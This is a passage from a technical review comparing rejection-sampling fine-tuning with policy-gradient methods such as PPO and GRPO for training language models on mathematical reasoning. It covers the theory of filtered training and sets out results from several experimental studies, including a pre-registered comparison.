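$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(y)\right]$$

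For any positive number $z$, $z \ge 1 + \log z$. Applying this to the ratio $\pi/\mu$ gives

$$J \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y) \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, the right-hand side is proportional to the log-likelihood of the filtered dataset, so RFT maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that the inequality is older than language models and comes from a method called reward-weighted regression.

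The two sides are equal, with equal gradients, when $\pi = \mu$, and they diverge as the policy moves away from $\mu$. Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.1 and training raises the probability of every correct output by the same factor. When the true pass rate reaches 0.2, the bound is 0.17. When the model solves the prompt every time, the bound is only $0.1 \times (1 + \log 10) \approx 0.33$. The bound is therefore a good guide to the first steps of training but a poor one to the end of a long run on old data. Sampling again from the new policy makes the bound tight again, and on this view ReST and similar methods optimise a series of such bounds.

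Qin and Springenberg also propose tightening the bound without new samples. They multiply each stored example by $q/\mu$, where $q$ is a delayed copy of the current policy, so that examples the policy has come to favour count for more. Keeping $q$ closer to $\pi$ tightens the bound but makes the weights vary more, so they clip extreme values. They report better results than plain SFT on the same curated data, including 66.7% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares this method with its own, which scored higher in the end. Reweighting can only change how much each stored rollout counts relative to the others.

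The guarantee requires that rewards are never negative. Multiplying the inequality by a negative reward reverses it, so adding old failures with a reward of −1 removes the lower bound. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that the objective for stored failures has no upper limit, because training can always improve it by pushing the probability of some failure closer to zero, and without safeguards the model eventually breaks down. Fresh sampling avoids this problem because a failure that has become unlikely rarely appears again. Training on old successes alone is stable, but it holds the policy closer to $\mu$, which limits progress before the next round of sampling.

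Old samples also change the role of the baseline, which affects only noise when samples are fresh. Le Roux and colleagues prove that with old samples the baseline adds a KL term to the objective, so a positive baseline pushes the policy away from $\mu$ and a negative one pulls it back. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which turns rewards of 0 into negative advantages and exposes it to runaway failures once it reuses a batch. Clipping limits these failures, but it also soon stops the policy from learning from that batch. Two algorithms with the same objective on fresh samples can therefore train the policy differently when they make several updates per batch.

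### How far one round can move a model

A model that learned perfectly from a filtered dataset would reproduce the distribution of the selected outputs, so the distance between that distribution and the original model's measures how far one round of training would ideally move the model. A pass/fail filter preserves the relative probabilities of correct outputs. With a pass rate of $p$, it multiplies each of these probabilities by $1/p$, so the KL divergence from the original model is exactly $\log(1/p)$. Using natural logarithms, this is 0.11 at a pass rate of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.1. Drawing more rollouts provides more examples from the selected distribution but doesn't change it.

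With a graded reward, drawing more rollouts does move the target. Many researchers have used the following formula for the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ selection and the original model:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$, so using sixteen times as many rollouts makes the divergence about five times as large. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. In its example, a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability. Selection can at most make the model always produce the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $n$ becomes.

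Their proof assumes finitely many possible outputs and no two outputs with the same score. A pass/fail filter violates the second assumption, but the bound still holds if the selection rule breaks ties at random. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 64$, a $\delta$ of about one in 80,000 keeps the error below 0.1. Long chains of reasoning easily meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't.

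Selection also cannot make any output more than $n$ times as likely as before, because the output has to appear among the $n$ rollouts first. A solution that the model finds once in a million attempts will make up at most 64 in a million of the outputs selected by best-of-64. Repeated rounds can increase the likelihood further. If the model learned the selected distribution exactly in each round and the reward stayed the same, two rounds of best-of-4 would equal best-of-16, and a third would equal best-of-64. The three rounds would use 12 rollouts per prompt instead of 64.

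The mathematics above describes the target distribution, which real training can undershoot or overshoot. A few gradient steps may leave the model well short of it, while many passes over a small dataset can make the model memorise particular rollouts and move it beyond the bound. With a pass/fail filter, a model trained perfectly in the first round would already solve every training prompt that had at least one successful rollout. Later rounds help because training is imperfect and because the improved model solves some prompts for the first time.

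### The claim that GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO reduces to a repeated form of filtered SFT. Reinforcement learning usually involves a sequence of decisions, where each action changes the situation and the algorithm must work out which actions contributed to the reward. In the usual set-up for language models, the situation is the text so far, each action appends a token, and the reward arrives at the end. GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the whole rollout amounts to a single choice, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, where a learner sees a context (here the prompt), picks one option and receives a reward.

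From there the algebra is short. They drop the KL penalty, assume that clipping never takes effect and separate the correct rollouts from the wrong ones. What remains is an update that raises the log-probability of the correct rollouts and lowers that of the wrong ones, with weights that depend on the pass rate. Each step rests on an assumption:

| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The verifier gives only 1 or 0 | A reward model gives graded scores |
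| Every token in a rollout has the same advantage | PPO's value model gives each token its own |
| The text grows only through the policy's own tokens | Search results or a user's replies enter the text |
| Probability ratios stay inside the clipping range | The algorithm makes many updates on one batch |
| There is no KL penalty | GRPO as DeepSeek introduced it has one |

The algebra is sound within these limits, but "supervised fine-tuning" is a loose name for the result. Ordinary SFT, and RFT as most teams practise it, never lowers the probability of a wrong answer. The version that Samineni and colleagues match to GRPO gives correct rollouts a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1. Apart from its division by length and its removal of groups with uniform results, this version is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, so one could just as fairly say that they reduced filtered fine-tuning to reinforcement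 learning.

On fresh samples, the expected update is the same whether a team trains on successes, on failures or on both, apart from a factor of two. Training on successes amounts to a baseline of 0, training on failures to a baseline of 1, and training on both with equal weights to a baseline of 1/2, and the choice affects only the noise. This fits Samineni and colleagues' experiments on easy problems, where these variants had broadly similar scores. But the failures-only version fell far behind on a harder task that the starting models almost never solved. When nearly every rollout fails, training on failures makes a great many outputs less likely but gives little information about which ones should become more likely.

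The equal weights also differ from GRPO's, which depend on the pass rate, so the two updates optimise different functions of $p$. Their equivalence for one batch does not establish how much repeated training can improve a model. Samineni and colleagues suggest that current methods may only refine abilities that the base model already has. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, because even selection alone can multiply the probability of a rare solution in every round.

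Samineni and colleagues trace a further effect to the same assumptions. GRPO divides a rollout's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, which they offer as a possible explanation for why responses grow longer during training. However, the division by length is optional. Dr. GRPO, a variant they cite, removes it and still treats all tokens in a rollout alike.

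### Why new samples can help in preference training

Filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning share much of their mathematics, which suggests that a fixed dataset might work as well as fresh sampling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines this question for training on human preferences. Developers can run DPO directly on the preference pairs, or train a reward model on those pairs and use it to judge new outputs. The second route adds no human information. The paper proves that both routes lead to the same policies if the optimisation is exact and the reward models can represent exactly the same set of preferences as the policies.

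The second route did better in practice. The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that summarises online posts, and kept the DPO loss and hyperparameters the same. For the online version, a reward model trained on the same preference data ranked 25 new outputs per prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The starting model won 26.2% of the comparisons, DPO on the original pairs won 49.7%, and DPO on the new pairs won 56.1%. A second pass over the original pairs reached only 52.2%, so extra training steps alone do not explain the gap.

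*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Limited data may be enough to learn a simple judge, and the search for a policy then covers only policies that are best according to some simple judge. Training directly on the pairs has to search among all policies, which takes more data. The paper finds less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives it tests, such as better regularisation, but does not rule those out completely.

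The theorem applies only partly to mathematics and code. A learned reward model adds no information beyond the preferences it was trained on, whereas an answer checker or a set of unit tests adds information each time it judges a new rollout. Fresh samples therefore have a more direct advantage in these domains, because checking them shows which of the current model's outputs are right.

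## Experiments that compare rejection sampling with policy-gradient training

When samples are fresh, training on successes alone moves a model in the same average direction as a policy gradient. But samples are often old, gradients are noisy, and the methods weight easy and hard prompts differently, so one method can do better than the other. Several teams have trained the same model both ways on the same problems. In 2024, filtered fine-tuning did slightly better than PPO, but in a pre-registered comparison in 2026, GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning by 8 to 11 percentage points.

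### Expert iteration and PPO on Llama 2

Havrilla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the human solutions in GSM8K. For expert iteration, they drew 96 rollouts per question and retrained the original model on the distinct correct ones, for two rounds. For PPO, they drew 4 rollouts per question, 1,024 at a time, and made four passes over each batch. Some PPO runs used the answer check as the reward, while others used a reward model that predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each model solved.

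| Training | 7B, one greedy answer | 13B, one greedy answer | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| PPO with the answer check | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
| PPO with the reward model | 46 | 51 | 79 | 83 |

Expert iteration scored about 2 points higher than the best PPO runs. That margin is small for a test of roughly 1,300 questions, where each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. When both methods started without human solutions, PPO was instead one point ahead on GSM8K, at 32% against 31% for the smaller model and 41% against 40% for the larger. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration was ahead, at 58% against 44% for the smaller model and 69% against 51% for the larger.

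When training started from the fine-tuned models, PPO peaked after about 60,000 rollouts, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory requirements slowed its sampling. In the GSM8K runs without human solutions, cutting expert iteration from 96 rollouts per question to 4 reduced its total number of rollouts to PPO's level and lowered its accuracy by a few points.

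Havrilla and colleagues attribute the near-tie to limited exploration. Neither method found many solutions that the starting model could not already produce, so both trained on similar data, and a more sophisticated update had little more to learn from. As evidence, they note that pass@96 differed little between methods. A model with only half the supervised training already had a pass@96 of 76%, close to the 77% to 80% that the 7B models reached after PPO or expert iteration. Training also converged quickly, and rewards for intermediate steps didn't help.

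They add that in text generation, appending a token always has the same effect, whereas PPO does best in environments with a lot of randomness. They also expect the result to hold only where the reward is reliable. Earlier studies of training on human preferences found that PPO outperformed expert iteration, perhaps because its clipping and KL penalty stop the policy from exploiting a flawed reward model.

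### RAFT, RAFT++ and GRPO on competition mathematics

GRPO had largely replaced PPO in research on mathematical reasoning by the time Xiong and colleagues ran their comparison in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and Llama-3.2-3B-instruct on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems ranging from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, the current model generated 4 rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts. They tested on Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench, and averaged over 16 answers per question at a temperature of 1.0. They left out AIME 2024 because trends on its 30 problems were too noisy.

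Two of the algorithms were new. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. For every token in a correct rollout, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is that ratio. This is PPO's term with an advantage of 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for wrong ones. The clipping matters because the algorithm makes more than one update per batch. RAFT++ therefore never learns from a failure, but its loss comes from PPO, so a good result for RAFT++ is only partly a good result for ordinary RFT.

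The other new algorithm, Reinforce-Rej, is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, except that it drops every prompt whose four rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

| Algorithm | Learns from failures | Average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | not tested |
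| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT, the version closest to ordinary RFT, finished 4.0 points behind GRPO on the Qwen model and 2.5 behind on Llama. It almost matched PPO on Qwen and beat REINFORCE on Llama. RAFT++, which adds the ratio and clipping, cut the gap to GRPO to 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. With Qwen, it scored slightly higher than GRPO on Olympiad Bench (43.3% against 42.2%). On Qwen, at least, correcting for slightly old samples made a much bigger difference than the choice between RAFT++ and GRPO. The correction needed both parts, because a version with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

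Xiong and colleagues say they tuned each algorithm's batch size, mini-batch size and learning rate for best performance. They don't report error bars or how many training runs each score is based on. Averaging 16 answers per question reduces the noise from sampling answers, but it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points in the table therefore aren't enough to rank the algorithms, and even the 4-point gap is based on one score per method.

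RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. The policy's entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and improvement slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues infer that the policy had stopped producing varied reasoning, so it learned little from new rollouts. They tested this on the Llama model by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability before their gradient disappears. A token with a probability of 1%, for example, can rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2%. Entropy stabilised and RAFT++ did better late in training. The result fits the explanation, although the higher limit also allows larger updates in general.

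### Which part of GRPO improves on REINFORCE

GRPO outscored plain REINFORCE by 2.4 points on the Qwen model and 4.2 on Llama. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of REINFORCE at a time and compared the reward during training on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Change to REINFORCE | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop prompts whose rollouts are all wrong | The largest gain in reward |
| Drop prompts whose rollouts are all correct | Little gain |
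| Drop both (Reinforce-Rej) | Slightly more reward and steadier entropy |
| Drop both and divide by the standard deviation | Little further gain |
| Subtract the group's mean reward | No gain, and a larger KL divergence |

"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning: from Rejection Sampling to Reinforce" concludes that most of GRPO's improvement over REINFORCE comes from ignoring prompts on which every rollout fails, and little comes from normalising rewards. When all four rollouts for a prompt fail, each has a weight of −1 in REINFORCE and an advantage of 0 in GRPO.

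Such prompts are not harmful on average, however. With rewards of 1 and −1, the expected REINFORCE update for a prompt with pass rate $p$ is $2\nabla p$. The part that comes from groups of $G$ failures is

$$-\frac{1}{G}\,\nabla (1-p)^G = (1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

which also points towards a higher pass rate. For four rollouts and a pass rate of 5%, it makes up 43% of the expected update. The harm must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the noise in updates based only on failures or from repeated updates on the same batch.

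The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Subtracting the mean reward also gives an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, so this variant should have gained as much as dropping the group did, but it didn't gain at all. Dropping a prompt may also make the updates from the remaining prompts larger, if the software averages the loss over only those prompts. Run-to-run variation could also explain the mismatch. The experiment shows that dropping all-wrong prompts helped REINFORCE on this model, but it leaves some doubt about why GRPO did better.

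### Filtered fine-tuning with and without failures

Samineni and colleagues used small Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models to test their claim that GRPO amounts to filtered fine-tuning. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. All methods drew 5 rollouts per prompt from the current policy at every training iteration and used the same learning rate.

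Their filtered method comes in a version that trains on successes only and one that also lowers the probability of failures, with a constant weight of 0.5 on each side. Both versions include probability ratios and clipping and skip prompts whose rollouts all have the same result. The version with failures is therefore very close to Reinforce-Rej, although Samineni and colleagues describe Reinforce-Rej as leaving out negative samples. (By its definition, Reinforce-Rej leaves out whole prompts and keeps the failures on the others.) The scores are percentages of test problems solved:

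| Model and task | GRPO | Filtered, successes and failures | Filtered, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

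The version with failures scored within 2 points of GRPO in six of the seven rows. It was also close to GRPO on GSM8K with larger models, scoring 83.7% against 82.4% with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.5% against 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. Constant weights did about as well as GRPO's, which supports the view that GRPO's particular weights matter little.

Training on successes alone, the version that resembles RFT, trailed GRPO on GSM8K with all four models, by 2.6 to 4.7 points. Plain RAFT had trailed by about the same amount in the larger experiment on competition problems. Results on Countdown were inconsistent. The successes-only version beat GRPO by 6 points with the smallest model, tied with it on Llama, and lost by 18 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Samineni and colleagues describe that 18-point gap as GRPO doing slightly better. Their tables have no error bars, so some of this spread may come from variation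 between runs.

The ranking of the methods can also reverse when the test changes. On MATH-500, a harder test than GSM8K, the Llama-3.2-3B model trained on GSM8K with GRPO scored 34.0%, below the untrained model's 40.8%. The two filtered versions scored 49.4% with failures and 48.6% without. With Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO scored highest on the same test.

A later comparison found smaller gaps with two of its three models and a much larger one with the third. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K questions with 8 rollouts each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Averaged over five English-language mathematics tests, GRPO beat RAFT by 37.3% to 36.0% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 20.1% to 19.0% with Llama-3.2-1B.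 With Qwen2.5-0.5B, RAFT lowered the average score from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%.

One possible cause of the collapse is that RAFT keeps the highest-ranked rollout for each prompt even when all of them are wrong. A small model fails more often, so more wrong answers enter its training data. A filter that accepts only correct answers would have excluded them. Carrino and colleagues did not test this explanation.

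### A pre-registered comparison on 100 prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) examined whether RFT could match GRPO with the same prompts and verifier. Each synthetic problem gives a range of integers and a few filters and transformations to apply, and the answer is a single number, such as the count or the median. Because a program generates the problems, it can check every answer exactly. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA.

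Chaudhry committed the hypotheses, the predictions and a criterion for success in September 2026, before any training run. A difference between two methods counted only if it was more than twice the spread between random seeds on 300 test problems and had the same sign on 200 harder problems. Each method had three seeds on each of three prompt sets:

- Easy: 100 problems that the base model solved at least 6 times out of 8.
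- Mixed: 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- Curated: the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved between 1 and 7 times out of 8.

The curated set contains the mixed-outcome prompts, which GRPO could learn from at the start of training. Some earlier work suggested that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring the other prompts. If so, RFT on the curated set should have recovered most of that advantage.

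GRPO ran for 300 steps with 8 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 19,200 rollouts. RFT drew 192 rollouts per prompt from the base model once, which also makes 19,200 for 100 prompts. On the curated set, RFT had only 14,016 rollouts, so the two methods did not have equal numbers there. So that RFT could not be faulted for poor tuning, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each prompt set, 27 runs in all, and kept the best on a validation set. GRPO used a single recipe, adapted from an earlier study. During the sweep, Chaudhry also found that the first RFT recipe had not trained the model to end its answers, which had raised the share cut off by the length limit to 36%. Chaudhry fixed the error and restarted the sweep.

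Before training, the base model answered 67.3% of the test problems correctly with greedy decoding. The table shows the averages over three seeds afterwards.

| Prompt set | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points | Lead with cut-off answers counted against GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

All three leads met the criterion, but only the comparison on the curated set was in the original plan, and Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results. Both methods had the same number of rollouts in those two comparisons, so the extra rollouts on the curated set can't explain GRPO's lead in general.

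GRPO improved most on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of them, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%, depending on the prompt set. On easy problems, every trained model scored between 92% and 97%. Two control runs tested whether GRPO's gain came from the verifier by changing the reward while keeping the mixed prompts and the same recipe. A random reward lowered test accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for clearly stating any final answer gave 63.7%, compared with 78.7% for the real verifier.

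### Checks on truncation and pass@64

Answers were limited to 4,352 tokens, and any answer that reached the limit scored zero. GRPO made answers longer, so up to 10.3% of its test answers in a run were cut off, compared with at most 3.3% for RFT. Even if every cut-off RFT answer is counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO still leads by 6 to 8 points, as the last column of the table above shows.

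The check failed on the 200 harder problems, where about 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the length limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from them. An exploratory test with twice the limit produced larger leads for GRPO on the curated set, 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder problems. However, 11% to 31% of GRPO's answers to the harder problems still hit the limit.

Training made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. At a temperature of 1.0, the average accuracy of single attempts rose from 42.5% for the base model to between 70% and 77% with GRPO. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98%, the GRPO models about 96% and the RFT models between 94% and 96%. The test could have shown a large loss of range but only a small gain, because the base model left just two problems unsolved.

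### Curated prompts and repeated sampling

RFT on only the curated prompts scored 2.7 points below RFT on the full mixed set, contrary to the prediction. Chaudhry does not conclude that curation hurts, because evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

The make-up of the sets suggests why the filter helped RFT so little. Curation removed 7 prompts that the base model had solved in all 8 attempts and 20 that it had never solved in 8. With 192 rollouts per prompt, all but 5 of the 100 mixed prompts produced at least one correct answer, so at least 15 of the 20 discarded hard prompts had a success that RFT could have used. Prompts that give no signal in a group of eight rollouts can still be useful to a method that samples each prompt many more times.

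Curation made no detectable difference to GRPO either, and the curated run scored 1.0 point lower. GRPO already ignores groups whose results are all the same, and in the mixed set the share of these groups rose from under 30% at the start of training to between 61% and 70% at the end. A list of useful prompts chosen using the base model goes out of date as the model improves.

Chaudhry then ran three rounds of iterated RFT on the curated prompts, with 64 rollouts per prompt in each round. The second and third rounds sampled from the latest model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of GRPO's 10.9 points, or about 30%. That share is approximate because 3.2 points is not far above the difference between machines. Iterated RFT also made more updates and trained on more rollouts than the single-round version.

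### Why the results disagree

The table shows the five comparisons. The last column compares the policy-gradient method (PPO for Havrilla and colleagues, GRPO for the rest) with training on successes alone, and a minus sign means that training on successes alone did better.

| Study | Training prompts | Rollouts per prompt for the filtered method | When the filtered method samples again | Policy-gradient lead in points |
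|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | About 7,500 | 96 per round | After each full round, two rounds in all | About −2 on GSM8K after SFT |
| Xiong and colleagues | About 860,000 | 4 | Every 1,024 prompts | 2.5 to 4.0 over RAFT, 0.2 to 0.8 over RAFT++ |
| Samineni and colleagues | About 7,500 to 8,000 | 5 | Every iteration | 2.6 to 4.7 on GSM8K, −6 to 18 on Countdown |
| Carrino and colleagues | 1,800 | 8 | Every batch | 1.1, 1.3 and 16.9 |
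| Chaudhry | 73 to 100 | 192 in one draw, or 64 per round | Never, or twice | 8.4 to 10.9, or 7.7 over iterated RFT |

Xiong and colleagues' results disagree with Chaudhry's by more than these figures show. Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy at a temperature of 1.0, while Chaudhry mainly measured the accuracy of a single greedy answer. At a temperature of 1.0, GRPO led RFT in Chaudhry's experiment by 17 points on the easy prompts, 23 on the mixed and 25 on the curated. Part of that lead probably comes from tidier answers, because the control run, which was rewarded for stating any answer, reached 60.3% on this measure and beat every single-round RFT model.

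The most obvious difference between rejection sampling and policy-gradient training is how often they draw new samples. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies a form of REINFORCE with an adjustable sampling frequency, drawing new rollouts once every $S$ gradient steps. With $S = 1$, it is ordinary REINFORCE. With a large $S$ and rewards of 1 and 0, it behaves like iterated RFT, fitting the policy to one filtered dataset at a time. Chaudhry's RFT made about 2,000 updates on a single set of samples, while GRPO drew new rollouts for each of its 300 updates.

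*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers by imitating its own correct rollouts of up to 3,500 tokens. One version sampled continually from the current model and kept its accuracy on MATH-500 while its answers became much shorter. The other trained on a fixed set, built with the same filter from the same number of questions, and lost substantial accuracy. Neither version used failures, so the gap comes from how the data was sampled.

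Drawing fresh samples during training doesn't fully explain these results, though. The filtered methods of Samineni and colleagues and Carrino and colleagues sampled throughout training and still usually scored 1 to 5 points below GRPO. Havrilla and colleagues sampled only twice, and their filtered method outperformed the policy-gradient method, which was PPO rather than GRPO.

How much old samples harm training may depend on the number of prompts. RFT on the mixed set had 7,961 correct rollouts for 95 prompts, about 84 each, and trained on them four times. The model saw correct solutions to the average problem more than 300 times, which encourages memorisation. In the first 100 iterations of Xiong and colleagues' runs, the model saw about 100,000 of the 860,000 prompts, so there was little reason to repeat a problem. GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment used each of the 100 mixed prompts 24 times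 on average, but generated new rollouts from the current model each time.

RFT's training data was also skewed towards easy prompts. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 training examples, or 7.5%. Chaudhry set no cap on the number of examples per prompt and names this as a possible weakness of the baseline. GRPO drew eight rollouts whenever it reached a hard prompt and gave a rare success a large weight. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, so a more balanced training set for RFT might have narrowed the gap. RAFT has the same skew in principle, but it draws new samples during training, so a hard prompt supplies more examples as the model learns to solve it. With a single draw, the prompt's share is fixed by how often the base model solved it.

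Chaudhry lists other differences between RFT and GRPO that the experiment doesn't separate: the use of failures, the comparison of rollouts within a group, the learning rate and, on the curated prompts, the number of rollouts. The learning rate and the number of rollouts can't explain all of GRPO's lead. On the easy and mixed prompts, the best RFT settings had the same learning rate as GRPO and both methods had 19,200 rollouts, yet GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points.

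Chaudhry's three GRPO runs on the easy prompts differed only in their random seeds, but they scored 70.0%, 75.3% and 77.7%. Results may vary less when training on hundreds of thousands of problems than on 100, but a spread of almost 8 points is a reason to be cautious about differences of 1 to 4 points between single runs. GRPO's lead over RFT in Chaudhry's study is better supported than the near-ties elsewhere, but it applies to one synthetic task and to an RFT recipe that barely improved on the base model.

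### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate the causes by changing them one at a time on Chaudhry's mixed prompts, with 19,200 rollouts for each version. The first and last rows below repeat existing runs.

| Version | New samples | Failures | Share of hard prompts in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Never | Ignored | Follows the base model's pass rate |
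| RFT with a cap per prompt | Never | Ignored | Raised |
| RFT with fresh samples | Every step | Ignored | Follows the current pass rate |
| Fresh successes with GRPO's positive weights | Every step | Ignored | Follows the current pass rate, with extra weight on rare successes |
| GRPO | Every step | Used | Equal numbers of rollouts |

If the capped version came close to GRPO, the skew towards easy prompts would be the main cause of the gap. If only the versions with fresh samples came close, the main cause would be old data. Any remaining gap between the last two rows would show how much failures contribute. Repeating the whole set of experiments with several thousand prompts would show whether old samples are harmful mainly when there are few prompts. Each GRPO run on the mixed set took about 9 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so three new versions with three seeds each would need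 only roughly 80 hours if they took as long.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares DPO runs that refresh the model generating rollouts every step, every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. Because DPO uses failures at every setting, the comparison can isolate the effect of fresh samples but not that of failures. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* isolates the effect of fresh samples when training only on successes, by comparing continual with fixed sampling. Chaudhry did not test RFT with new samples at every step, which would be most relevant to the conflict with Xiong and colleagues.

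Experiments comparing rejection sampling with policy-gradient training can't hold everything equal, because the methods use data differently. *HexIt* (2026) used expert iteration to train a policy, which was not a language model, to divide three-dimensional shapes into blocks. It also trained the policy with several policy-gradient algorithms, matching the number of rollouts and updates. Each iteration collected 1,024 episodes and then allowed 1,000 updates on them. Every policy-gradient version left the policy worse than it started, and PPO and GRPO collapsed unless a safeguard ended each iteration after 20 updates. Making 1,000 updates on one batch suits imitation of successful episodes far better than it suits an algorithm that depends on fresh samples. Chaudhry matched rollouts but let the number of updates differ, which is fairer to GRPO and makes sense when sampling takes most of the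 compute.

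## Experiments on failed samples and fresh samples

Unlike GRPO, RFT usually doesn't learn from failed rollouts or constantly resample from the current model. GRPO did both in Chaudhry's experiment, so its lead over one-round RFT could come from either. Other experiments have varied the two more separately, and their results suggest that training on failures mainly helps a model keep its outputs varied, while training on outputs close to the model's own protects its earlier skills, whether or not failures are included.

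### Finding the bad step in a wrong solution

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, an early study of failed samples, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written in the style of GSM8K and MATH. They then ran one round of RFT with up to four of the model's own correct solutions per problem, which improved results as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems. Models trained on even one self-written solution per problem scored more than a percentage point higher than models trained on the stronger models' solutions. The self-written solutions were more likely under the pretrained model, which probably made them easier to learn without memorisation.

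Adding more correct solutions for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps, which checking only the final answer doesn't detect. To test this, they inserted steps that usually lead to a wrong answer into solutions that still reached the right one. Training on these solutions left the model worse than it was before RFT.

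Failed rollouts can help to identify such steps, but the obvious method, DPO on pairs of a correct and a wrong solution, did not improve on the SFT model. Training on these pairs penalises every step of the wrong solution, including the good ones. Setlur and colleagues therefore had the model write several continuations from the end of each step to estimate the model's chance of still reaching the right answer from there.

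Suppose the chance of reaching the correct answer is 70% before the first step of a wrong solution, and 70%, 75%, 0% and 0% after its four steps. The advantage of a step is the change in this chance, so the four advantages are 0, +5, −75 and 0 percentage points. The third step is the mistake, but GRPO would give all four steps the same negative advantage.

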